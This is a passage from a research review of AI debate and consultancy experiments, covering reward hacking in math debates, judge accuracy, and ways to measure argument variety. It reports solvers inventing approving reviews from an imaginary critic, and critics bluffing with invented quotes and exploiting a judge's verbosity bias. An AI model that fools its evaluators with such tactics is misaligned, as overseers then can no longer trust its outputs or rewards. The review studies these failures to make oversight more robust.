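An example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concerns nine letters that arrive one at a time on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver reasons that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. It assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, but the secretary may already have typed it, or it may arrive after some of the others are done.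 If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is

Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 704

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose the k letters and the sum runs from k = 0 to 7.

The solver then adds imaginary reviews to its solution. In one, the critic checks five steps and finds no flaw, and in another, the judge says the logic is clean. The text ends with remarks about being rewarded. The real judge repeats the solver's argument and accepts the answer.

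The solver probably got this tactic from its prompt, which warns that an opponent called Bob will scrutinise the solution. The prompt includes this warning even in the baseline, where Bob never speaks, so the solver could invent his approval without being contradicted. When a real critic took part, the late-stage solver didn't impersonate Bob or show the other hacking behaviours seen in the baseline, although it still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

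The judge's behaviour also changed, even though its weights didn't. In the baseline, its visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, and its checks became superficial. With a critic, it kept working through the solution step by step. A specific objection, even a wrong one, may give the judge a reason to check the mathematics.

Showing the judge two solutions didn't have the same effect. In a preliminary experiment without a critic, the judge picked the better of two solutions to the same problem. Neither solution pointed out the other's flaws, and the solver learned to exploit this judge faster than in the ordinary baseline. This counts against the idea that seeing rival arguments side by side is enough to discourage tactics that exploit the judge, at least in mathematics.

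### What the critic learned

With the normal judge, the critic developed two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or not justified, which convinced the judge, and it objected to ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These objections sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

The first of the two strategies can contain many different objections, because a critic that points out a skipped step has to find a different step in each problem. Complaints about wording are easier to reuse, because most problems contain something that a determined reader could call ambiguous. The researchers identified both strategies through a partly automated reading of the outputs and didn't report how often each occurred, so the number of distinct objections is unknown.

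Two of the published critiques are written in the same style, although one makes a valid objection and the other doesn't. In the first, the solver looks for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic correctly objects that the solver's minimum relies on a value that no three positive numbers can produce. In the second, the solver has correctly found both numbers that make three terms a geometric sequence. The critic accuses it of contradicting itself about when a formula applies, but the judge checks the algebra and dismisses the complaint. Both critiques begin by declaring the solver wrong and then announce "the single, outcome-changing error", a phrase taken from the critic's instructions, so the wording doesn't help the judge tell which critique to believe.

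The critic's prompt affected its phrasing more than its behaviour. One version told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both produced the same adversarial critiques. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. Here the reward made the critics alike, whereas the experimenters' instructions may explain much of the similarity in the earlier hidden-story debates.

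The reason is easy to see from the critic's average reward:

R = (1 − a)·d + a·f

where a is the share of solutions that are correct, d is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, and f is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. For simplicity, this treats each debate as a single vote. At the solver's peak, a is about 0.75. Catching another 10% of the wrong solutions then adds 2.5 percentage points to the critic's average reward, while getting another 10% of the correct ones rejected adds 7.5. The critic is worth having because it catches mistakes, but it can earn three times as much by discrediting good work, if the judge lets it. The better the solver becomes, the stronger this temptation gets.

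In a separate experiment, the researchers used reference answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether or not the solution was correct. The critic improved slowly, although the same kind of model learned to classify the solutions accurately when it acted as the judge. The difficulty therefore lay in persuading the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

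Experiments with smaller training sets suggest why stock tactics spread easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, a solver rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. A solver rewarded by the judge had a smaller gap between its rewards on the two sets. The researchers' intuitive explanation is that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while solving each problem takes more specific skills. The same reasoning applies to debate, because a phrase that impresses the judge can work on any problem, while an objection about letter 9 is useful for only one.

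### Long critiques and invented quotes

The critic behaved this well only because the researchers limited the length of its critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. Training was stable at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate.

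Once a critic wins almost every debate, the solver learns little, because good and bad solutions earn nearly the same reward. A word limit prevents this but may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that debate training probably teaches players to hack the judge unless the experimenters restrict them.

Word limits weren't enough to prevent bluffing when the judge was weaker. In another experiment, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and restricted its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotes from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, often in bold or capital letters. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. The judge had the solution and could have checked the quotes against it, but it was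 easily swayed.

The mathematics debates had no quote checker. This may be one reason the critic learned to invent quotes while the hidden-story debaters learned to use real ones, although the tasks and judges also differed.

Letting the solver reply made the weak judge more reliable. The researchers compared a solver alone, a solver with a critic, and a solver that could also answer the critic. Each added turn slowed the decline in the judge's MCC and improved accuracy. With all three turns, the solver's accuracy under the weak judge nearly matched its accuracy in two-turn debates with the normal judge. In one example, the critic urges the judge to examine a derivative but doesn't identify a mistake. The solver replies that the derivative is standard and correct, and the judge accepts the solution.

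In its replies, the solver also turned to bold text, capitals and accusations against the critic, so the improvement didn't come from more civil debating. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics again. An additional turn can therefore help the judge even when both sides adopt the same aggressive style.

It isn't clear how much the critic needs to be trained for any of these benefits. In the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, frozen critics did no better than having no critic. According to the team's paper, Gould and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N selection instead of training and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic through self-play added little. The DeepMind paper also reports that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that an untrained critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers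 from wrong ones.

### A similar experiment in which the critic won

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time but had less success in protecting the judge. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, as both solver and critic on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the weaker judge with spurious critiques.

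These critiques condemned the solution in harsh, repetitive language whether or not it was correct. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes began by agreeing with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy continued to rise, perhaps because better solutions were still slightly more likely to be accepted.

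The DeepMind researchers think the main difference is the difficulty of the task. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, and the judge could already recognise most correct solutions. They suggest this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model, by contrast, still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise the solutions.

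The critic's incentives partly support this explanation, because an easy dataset gives the critic little to gain from honest work. If 95% of the solutions are correct, a critic that wins only when it finds a real mistake can average a reward of at most 0.05. Getting another 10% of the correct solutions rejected adds 19 times as much reward as catching another 10% of the wrong ones, compared with three times as much at the DeepMind solver's peak.

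But the results with different judges don't fit well with the idea that the main problem is a judge with no room to improve. Wells and colleagues also tried a stronger judge, a copy of the model they were training, whose verdicts were nearly perfect from the start. If the idea were right, the spurious critiques should have been worse with this judge, but they developed more slowly and did less damage than with the weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. With the DeepMind team's own weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff on problems that were still hard for the solver, which doesn't fit the idea well either.

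Critique length is at least as plausible an explanation. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words, for each piece of text, while the longest DeepMind limit was 150 words. The DeepMind critic also dominated when it had no length limit. Task difficulty can't explain why the normal judge later resisted it, because the problems were the same.

The two projects also used different models, prompts and training algorithms, and the main results of Wells and colleagues come from a single run of each kind. A direct test would train the same critic on an easy and a hard set of problems, limiting critiques to 100 words in some runs and 550 in others for each set. If the critic exploited the judge mainly on the easy problems, that would support the DeepMind explanation. If it did so mainly at the 550-word limit, critique length would matter more than task difficulty.

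## Whether uniform tactics crowd out refutations

If both debaters quote heavily and sound certain, the judge can still reach the right answer, because neither side gains an advantage. But these habits can take up space that a debater could have used for the one objection that defeats a false claim. In the hidden-story debates, refutation seems to have helped the judges little. That doesn't show that training was the cause, since a model not trained to win debates also refuted its opponents poorly.

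### Cancellation and the word budget

Suppose the judge's log-odds for the right answer are

L = t + s_h − s_d

where t is the advantage that the right answer gets from better arguments, and s_h and s_d are the amounts that style adds for the honest and the dishonest side. "Honest" here means only that the experimenters assigned that side the right answer. The judge's confidence in the right answer is σ(L) = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). All the figures below are illustrative, because no experiment has measured t or the value of style in this way.

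| Situation | Log-odds for the right answer | Judge's confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses the style | 1.0 | 73% |
| Both use it, at no cost to their arguments | 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Only the dishonest side uses it | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 55% |
| Both use it, and it fills a third of their words | 0.67 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.67 | 66% |

A style that both sides share is therefore safer than one that only the dishonest side uses. Self-play tends to produce a shared style, because the same model argues for right and wrong answers. In the last row, the effects of the two styles still cancel out, but each side has a third less space for its arguments. This gives the judge less argument to weigh, and the truth's advantage shrinks in proportion.

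Competition can push both sides into that last row even though it makes the judge less accurate. For example, the advantage of 1.0 could come from an honest case worth 2.0 and a dishonest case worth 1.0. Adopting the style removes a third of each side's case but adds 0.8. The honest side gains 0.8 − 0.67 = 0.13, and the dishonest side gains 0.8 − 0.33 = 0.47. Each side does better with the style whatever the other does, so a reward for winning favours it on both sides.

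The result changes if the honest case is stronger. If the honest case is worth 3.0 and the dishonest case 2.0, the honest side would lose 1.0 by adopting the style and gain only 0.8, so it should keep its arguments. The dishonest side would still have a net gain of 0.13. But the same weights produce both sides' speeches, so the model might also use the style on the honest side, where it does more harm than good.

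The harm also depends on which words the style replaces. If the lost third held only a tenth of the truth's advantage, the log-odds would fall to 0.9 and the judge's confidence to 71%. Greetings and repeated sentences can be cut with little harm, but losing a second or third objection may matter more.

Variety matters because a debater rarely knows which objection will settle the question. Suppose a speech has room for three objections, each with an independent 20% chance of being decisive, and the judge is right 95% of the time after hearing a decisive objection and 50% of the time otherwise. Three different objections include a decisive one in 49% of debates, so the judge is right 72% of the time. If the debater instead words the same objection three ways, accuracy falls to 59%, which is lower than the 66% the judge would reach after a shorter speech with only two different objections.

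### Three kinds of consultancy

If replies matter to the judge, accuracy should fall when the two sides can't read each other's speeches. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with three versions of consultancy. They trained one set of consultants and changed only how the judge heard them:

- Single consultancy is the ordinary format, in which the judge hears no case for the other answer.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates two single consultancies separately, one for each answer, and the experimenters average the results.
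- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote.

They also split the questions by difficulty, counting a question as easy if the supervised debate model picked the right answer when it could choose which one to defend. It did so 66% of the time. The accuracies below are averages over several versions of each model from the training run, not just the final one.

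| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing a case for each answer adds 4 percentage points, even when the judge hears the two cases separately. Part of this gain may come from averaging, which corrects a judge that is consistently too trusting or too sceptical. Putting the cases side by side adds another 3 points. All the differences between debate and double consultancy, including the chance to answer the opponent, account for only the remaining 2 points.

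Even those 2 points may have little to do with replies, because the debaters and consultants had different training. Arnesen and colleagues trained some models to give only one speech. Nobody can reply in that setting, so debate and double consultancy are identical when the judge reads them. The judge was equally accurate with the earliest versions of the debater and the consultant. By halfway through training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant. Training against an opponent therefore helped even without replies, and a similar benefit could explain the whole gap in the two-speech experiment.

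Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the gap is small either because the debaters don't meaningfully refute each other or because the judge doesn't benefit from their refutations. They found exchanges that look like refutation, including the ones in the debate about the travelling family, but little evidence that these affected the verdicts.

The results by difficulty complicate this conclusion. Debate leads double consultancy by only 0.3 points on easy questions but by 3.7 points on hard ones. Replies might matter most on hard questions, where the wrong answer looks more plausible and a refutation would be most useful. But only about 150 of the 433 test questions were hard, so the larger gap could be partly chance. The difference in training could also have had more effect on those questions.

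Refutation would look far more valuable if debate were compared only with single consultancy. Khan and colleagues found a 22-point gap between the two with a GPT-4-Turbo judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If a judge always believes the consultant, its accuracy is 50%, however good the arguments are. Much of the 22-point gap may therefore come from the judge's readiness to believe the consultant, which a second speaker corrects just by arguing for the other answer.

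Double consultancy also removes less refutation than it seems to. Its consultants know both answers and are instructed to criticise the one they aren't defending. In the invented story about the spaceship captain, a consultant defending the fuel leak can quote the crew's vote of support before anyone alleges a mutiny. When there are only two possible answers, a speaker can make many of the best objections in advance. The comparison therefore measures how much the judge gains from debaters reading each other's speeches, rather than from objections in general.

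### More rounds of debate

Giving debaters more chances to reply didn't help either. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, the judge was as accurate with one-speech debates as with two-speech debates. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds between copies of GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate as a judge but didn't improve, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments so that each side could criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third.

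Khan and colleagues suggest that the wrong side becomes more persuasive in later rounds, and that better quotes from the right side might prevent this. But as the rounds went on, the preference model they used to choose the speeches gave higher probabilities to the right side and lower ones to the wrong side, which suggests that the wrong side became less persuasive.

Both results can be true, because accuracy depends only on which answer the judge prefers. If a judge's confidence in the right answer rises from 70% to 85%, the verdict stays the same. Later rounds might therefore make the judge more confident in correct verdicts without reversing many wrong ones. The preference model also evaluated each new speech against a placeholder instead of a real reply, so its probabilities don't show how the judge would have reacted to one.

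Human judges seem to have used the later rounds. None of the 16 respondents to Khan and colleagues' questionnaire said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 7 thought more than three rounds would be useful. The experiment with up to six rounds used only model judges, so it can't show whether people would have benefited from the extra rounds.

Crowding out would explain why extra rounds don't help. If debaters fill each round with the same quotes and accusations, the judge learns little after the opening speeches. But extra rounds would also fail to help if the opening speeches already contained every important point. In the mathematics experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver's reply to the critic helped when the judge was weak, but showed no benefit in preliminary runs with the normal judge. That judge already performed well with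 a single critique, which left little for the reply to improve.

### Debates that human judges got wrong

Khan and colleagues looked for the causes of every wrong verdict in their final test with human judges. The judges gave 953 verdicts and got 161 wrong, with error rates of 12% in debates and 22% in consultancies. The researchers read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and could label a verdict with more than one cause. The percentages they published imply that about 57 of the wrong verdicts came from debates.

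Michael and colleagues had done a similar analysis of debates between people, with about 24 wrong verdicts. The two teams used slightly different labels, and a dash means a team had no matching label.

| Problem | Khan and colleagues, model debaters | Michael and colleagues, human debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side used evidence poorly | 67% | 46% |
| Honest side didn't respond adequately to the opponent | 26% | 21% |
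| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 25% | 38% |
| Right answer was hard to show by quotation | 26% | – |
| Judge ended the debate after one round | – | 25% |

In the model debates, the story often contained a passage that clearly supported the right answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims, but the honest debater didn't quote it. Debaters also often repeated quotes from earlier rounds when they could have presented new evidence.

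This is what crowding out would look like. A debater that has learned to fill its speeches with quotes can do so with any verified passage, including one it has already used. In the captain story, it might quote the log in all three rounds and never mention that the captain gave the order before the crew began to complain. The answers that are hard to support with a quote also fit this explanation. If an answer depends on something that never happens in the story, or on a motive the reader has to infer, the debater needs to explain its reasoning, and a speech full of quotes leaves little room for that.

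Limited skill would produce the same errors. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and a model may not recognise the decisive passage even with plenty of space to quote it. The error analysis covers only the speeches that reached the judge, but best-of-16 selection leaves 15 rejected drafts for each of them. If any of those drafts contained the missing passage, selection discarded a better refutation; otherwise, the model probably hadn't found it.

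The percentages also lack a baseline. They describe only debates that ended in a wrong verdict, and honest debaters may have made the same mistakes in many debates that they won. Suppose judges were wrong in 12% of all debates, and honest debaters used evidence poorly in 67% of those. If they also used it poorly in 20% of the correctly judged debates, judges would be wrong in 31% of debates with poor evidence and 5% of debates with good evidence. If they used it poorly in 60% of the correctly judged debates, those error rates would be 13% and 10%, and using evidence better would hardly matter.

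### Human debaters and untrained GPT-4

The experiment by Michael and colleagues is a useful comparison because the researchers prompted GPT-4 to debate without training it to win or selecting its most persuasive speeches. Even so, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated how well debaters engaged with their opponent's arguments on a five-point scale, giving GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and humans 2.5.

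Repeated quotes and weak replies can therefore appear without any pressure to win debates. This is the best evidence that limited skill alone could explain the errors Khan and colleagues found. Crowding out remains possible, because selection could have made an existing weakness worse. To test this, researchers would need the same ratings for one model before and after optimisation.

With human debaters, judges were right more often in debates than in consultancies, while with GPT-4 there was no significant difference. People's better refutations may not fully explain why debate helped only with human debaters, because people also presented far more evidence. The two sides together quoted 362 characters of new text per round, compared with 127 when GPT-4 debated. People were also better at defending wrong answers. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, compared with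 13% for GPT-4, so debate had more room to improve on consultancy when people argued.

An opponent may help the judge even without objecting. Human consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than two human debaters combined (402 characters versus 362). Michael and colleagues suggest this is because a judge has little reason to believe a consultant without quotes, whereas a claim in a debate becomes more credible if the opponent can't refute it.

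A uniform style could make a debater's objections and silences less informative to the judge. If a debater accuses its opponent of misreading the story in every speech, the judge learns nothing from the accusation. If a debater only ever objects to missing quotes, the judge also learns nothing when that debater leaves a false claim unchallenged. Silence counts in a claim's favour only if the opponent can find different kinds of mistakes and doesn't allege mistakes that aren't there.

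Rhetoric was a minor cause of error in the human debates. Michael and colleagues attributed 8% of the wrong verdicts (two debates) partly to the judge being persuaded by rhetoric and style, and 13% (three debates) to the judge relying on superficial behaviour. Missing evidence was a much more common cause, so a debater's style probably matters more because it displaces other content than because it sways the judge directly. This might not hold for debaters trained to please a judge, because they would learn the rhetoric that works best.

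### The case that training removed only weak arguments

There is a strong case that convergence did no harm. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on both easy and hard questions (p < 0.0001 for each). If training had removed the refutations that judges need, the harm should have been clearest on the hard questions. None of the corresponding trends for consultants was significant, so the judge wasn't just becoming more accurate with any model that had trained longer.

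Less variety in arguments can also help the judge, as when a debater replaces five weak objections with one good quote. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, the honest side's advantage grew under best-of-N selection, even though this method discards many poor arguments for wrong answers and so might be expected to help the dishonest side most.

Given this evidence, the harm from crowding out probably didn't outweigh the benefits of the rest of training. Smaller losses could still have occurred, because accuracy combines every effect of training. For example, the 4-point gain that Arnesen and colleagues measured could consist of 6 points gained from better evidence and 2 points lost from missing refutations.

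Self-play can also hide the loss of refutations, because both sides' arguments narrow together. In the captain story, a model that always answers the mutiny theory with the captain's log wins easily if its copy never challenges the log. Accuracy in self-play and win rates against other versions of the same model would not reveal that the model no longer uses the order of events or the crew's vote.

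None of these studies counted distinct refutations before and after training, so there is no direct evidence of whether training removed good refutations, bad ones or both. The closest measure comes from the study by Michael and colleagues, in which judges rated how well debaters engaged with each other, but those debaters were people and an untrained model.

### Critics that judges can use

Experiments from 2026 suggest that a good objection can help a judge considerably, provided the judge checks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. A proposer gives an answer, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and a weaker model that can see the whole problem judges whether the answer is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer argues for its own answer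 without a critic.

The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge models, and made no significant difference for the other two. When debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted wrong answers less often. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate of rejecting right answers barely changed.

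In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. One of these judges, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, depending on the format. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised the critic's opinion. The critic's lack of advantage and the drop in checking occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

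The gpt-oss result shows why a judge's accuracy is a poor test of whether refutations have been lost. If a judge doesn't check objections, its accuracy may stay the same whether the critic makes a precise objection or a stock complaint. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues used may have had the same problem. When accuracy doesn't change after experimenters remove the replies, the replies may have contained no good refutations, or the judge may have ignored the ones they did contain.

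As in the hidden-story debates, additional speeches made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. But here the critic reads the proposer's answer before writing anything, so its opening is already a refutation, such as an input that makes a program fail or a rule that a puzzle answer breaks. Only the exchange after that opening adds little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also notes that later speeches could still be useful in training, for example by providing more varied examples, but its experiments couldn't detect such a benefit.

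A better critic should therefore help, but optimising a critic to win may not make it better. Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic on 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every solution-critique pair. They could then vary how strictly they selected solutions for winning, and do the same for critiques, without generating new text.

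Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding a critic, without selecting among its critiques, prevented this on the programming and proof questions. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. But the estimates are noisy, and Arcadia Alignment doesn't treat them as conclusive evidence that optimising the critic is useless.

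The averages combine questions with very different results. Selecting critiques helped on 5 of the 10 programming questions, where the stronger critiques more often identified an input for which the program gives the wrong result. It hurt on a question where even the best critiques failed to identify one.

In one example, a token moves at random on a star-shaped network until it has visited every point. A program uses the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1) for the average number of moves with N arms of length M. The judge gives the program a 59% chance of being right after the weaker of two critiques and 0% after the stronger. The critiques are written in much the same style. Both describe the formula as almost certainly wrong and test it on the same three small cases. In the third case, two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also gets 6 and finds no error, while the stronger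 one gets 4 and presents this as a counterexample.

The correct number is 5. The first move takes the token to the end of one arm. Let h be the average number of moves from there to the other end. The token first returns to the centre, then has an equal chance of reaching the new end or going back to where it was, so

h = 2 + h/2

which gives h = 4 and a total of 5. The program is wrong, as the stronger critique says, but the critique's arithmetic is wrong too. Selection found an objection that was specific, persuasive and correct in its conclusion, even though the calculation behind it was faulty. The uniform style didn't prevent the critic from producing a useful refutation, because the one detail that mattered could still vary.

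This method can't show whether training would have the same effect, because Arcadia Alignment selects critiques separately for each question, so a habit that wins on one question can't spread to the others. The critics also couldn't reason privately, and they sometimes proposed and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them.

In a follow-up comment, the researchers separated two effects of sampling more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but selecting the most damaging critiques did little, except on the programming questions when the proposer could also reply. This could mean several independent critics are more useful than one highly optimised critic, because each might notice a different flaw. However, averaging also reduces random error in the judge's scores, which would help even if all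 50 critiques made the same objection.

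## Measuring and preserving variety in arguments

Finding out whether several critics notice different flaws or repeat the same one requires counting the distinct flaws they raise, but the debate projects counted words, quotes and wins. Researchers studying other kinds of model output have developed measures of variety that would also work on debate speeches. These measures can give opposite answers, because some compare wording and others compare reasons.

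### Two sets of speeches and four measures

In the invented story about the spaceship captain, suppose a model writes three short speeches against the claim that the captain feared a mutiny:

- The captain gave the order before anyone complained.
- Nobody had objected when the ship turned around.
- Crew members started grumbling only after the reversal.

Another model writes these three:

- My opponent misreads the story, because the log blames a leak.
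- My opponent misreads the story, because the crew backed the captain.
- My opponent misreads the story, because the order preceded the complaints.

The first model has one reason and three ways of putting it. The other has three reasons and one way of putting them.

The easiest measure to compute is based on repeated phrases. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) defines Distinct-n as the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The first model's speeches contain 21 two-word sequences, all different, so their Distinct-2 is 1. The other model's speeches contain 30, and 18 of them are different, so their Distinct-2 is 0.6. The first model therefore looks more varied on this measure, even though it has only one objection.

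Entropy over labelled lines of attack reverses the ranking. A reader labels each speech with the reason it gives, and the exponential of the entropy of those labels is the effective number of lines. This number, which fell from 4 to 3.1 in the earlier DPO example, is 1 for the first model here and 3 for the second. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applies the same idea to longer texts. Its method splits a model's answers into separate claims, groups the claims that mean the same thing, and calculates the diversity of the groups with a formula ecologists use to count species.

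Neither measure takes account of whether a reason is sound. If the second model added a speech claiming that the crew were robots, which the story never says, its effective number of lines would rise to 4, but it would still have only three good objections. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and defines diversity as the expression of different valid knowledge, however the model phrases it. For debate, the equivalent is the number of distinct valid refutations in k sampled speeches. If each valid line i appears in a share pᵢ of the model's speeches, the expected number is

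Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

| Measure | One reason, three wordings | Three reasons, one wording | Same, plus the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | – |
| Effective number of lines | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Distinct valid refutations | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The variety a researcher finds depends heavily on the number of speeches sampled. An argument that appears in 5% of a model's speeches will appear at least once in only 40% of sets of ten, but in 92% of sets of fifty. A researcher who reads ten speeches could easily conclude that training had removed an argument the model still makes.

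Average embedding distance measures variety without labels. An embedding model turns each speech into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two speeches is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and this distance is averaged over all pairs. But wording and topic also affect the lists, and speeches about the same captain share much of both.

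Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, tested how well embeddings detect repetition in debates between four language models. Human annotators labelled how far the later argument repeated the earlier one in 200 pairs. The rank correlation between these labels and the embedding similarity was only 0.195, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A language model that read both arguments reached 0.553. Embeddings do poorly partly because a rebuttal often reuses the wording of the argument it answers. "The log shows a leak" and "the log doesn't show a leak" are almost identical in wording and subject, but the second rebuts the first. Lai therefore uses embedding similarity only for averages over many debates.

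Comparing separate samples of the same side's speech should be easier, because none of them is a reply to another. In *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged whether pairs of separately written essays made substantially the same main argument, and it agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of the pairs. A model may therefore be a practical way to label a debater's lines of attack, although someone would still need to check against the story whether each attack is valid.

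A measure of variety that works for analysis can fail as a training reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes rewarding a model for using four-word sequences that its other answers didn't contain. On mathematics problems, the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or musing about how hard the problem was, and its accuracy fell. A debater rewarded for new phrases would probably find similar tricks.

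### What preference training does to variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early account of the loss of variety, compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and best-of-N selection. Reinforcement learning made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Among debaters, greater similarity across prompts would look like a single style for every question.

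More recent measurements show that phrase counts can mislead. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* took 16 samples per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model, on 15 tasks. The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the two fully trained versions, Think and Instruct. On a story-writing task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Think wrote more similar stories in more varied language, like the model that rephrases one objection about the captain.

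Even so, a smaller embedding distance doesn't prove that the content has become uniform. The stories were still logically distinct according to a classifier that checks whether texts contradict or imply each other.

Some of the lost variety also consisted of mistakes. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss remained on the mathematics tasks. Less than 10% remained on one programming task, so nearly all the lost variety there came from wrong programs. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that preference-tuned models keep more variety among their high-quality outputs than other models do. The same could be true of models trained to debate.

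Narrowing does the most damage when the most frequent answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, choosing the most frequent of 16 answers made every Olmo model less accurate, because the samples repeated the same misconception. Sampling more speeches from a debater would not help either if every speech contained the same misreading of the story.

Kim and colleagues counted arguments themselves, in essays by people and by five leading models from different companies. The essays answered questions from *New York Times* debates, such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The researchers call an argument unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlaps with it. Because larger groups make matches more likely, they calculate the expected rate for a sample of fixed size m:

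U = (1/N) Σ C(N − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1)

Here N is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of others that overlap with argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose six of ten speeches use the captain's log, three use the order of events, and one uses the crew's vote. In samples of two, 60% of the speeches are unique on average. In the full set of ten, only the speech about the vote is unique, so the rate is 10%.

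In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. For example, all five models recommended basic hygiene and warned against a neurotic pursuit of sterility. Experimenters assign debaters their answers, so a better comparison for debate is between essays that share a main argument. Among those, 41.0% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often cited a specific case, while the models tended to rely on general principles.

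There are no comparable essays from before preference training, so we can't tell how much of the uniformity came from it. A unique argument can also be bad. Still, the essays show that models that easily write fluent arguments may offer few different reasons.

Two of these results seem likely to carry over to debaters. Olmo's Think version lost variety by imitating a narrow set of examples from two teacher models, and most of the examples for Arnesen's debater came from just one model. Varied wording could also hide a loss of variety in debaters' reasons, as it hid a similar loss in story-writing. How much variety debaters would lose is much harder to predict, because nobody has measured it before and after training. A hidden story also supplies different evidence for each question, which may keep a debater's objections more varied than those in an opinion essay.

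### Asking for different arguments

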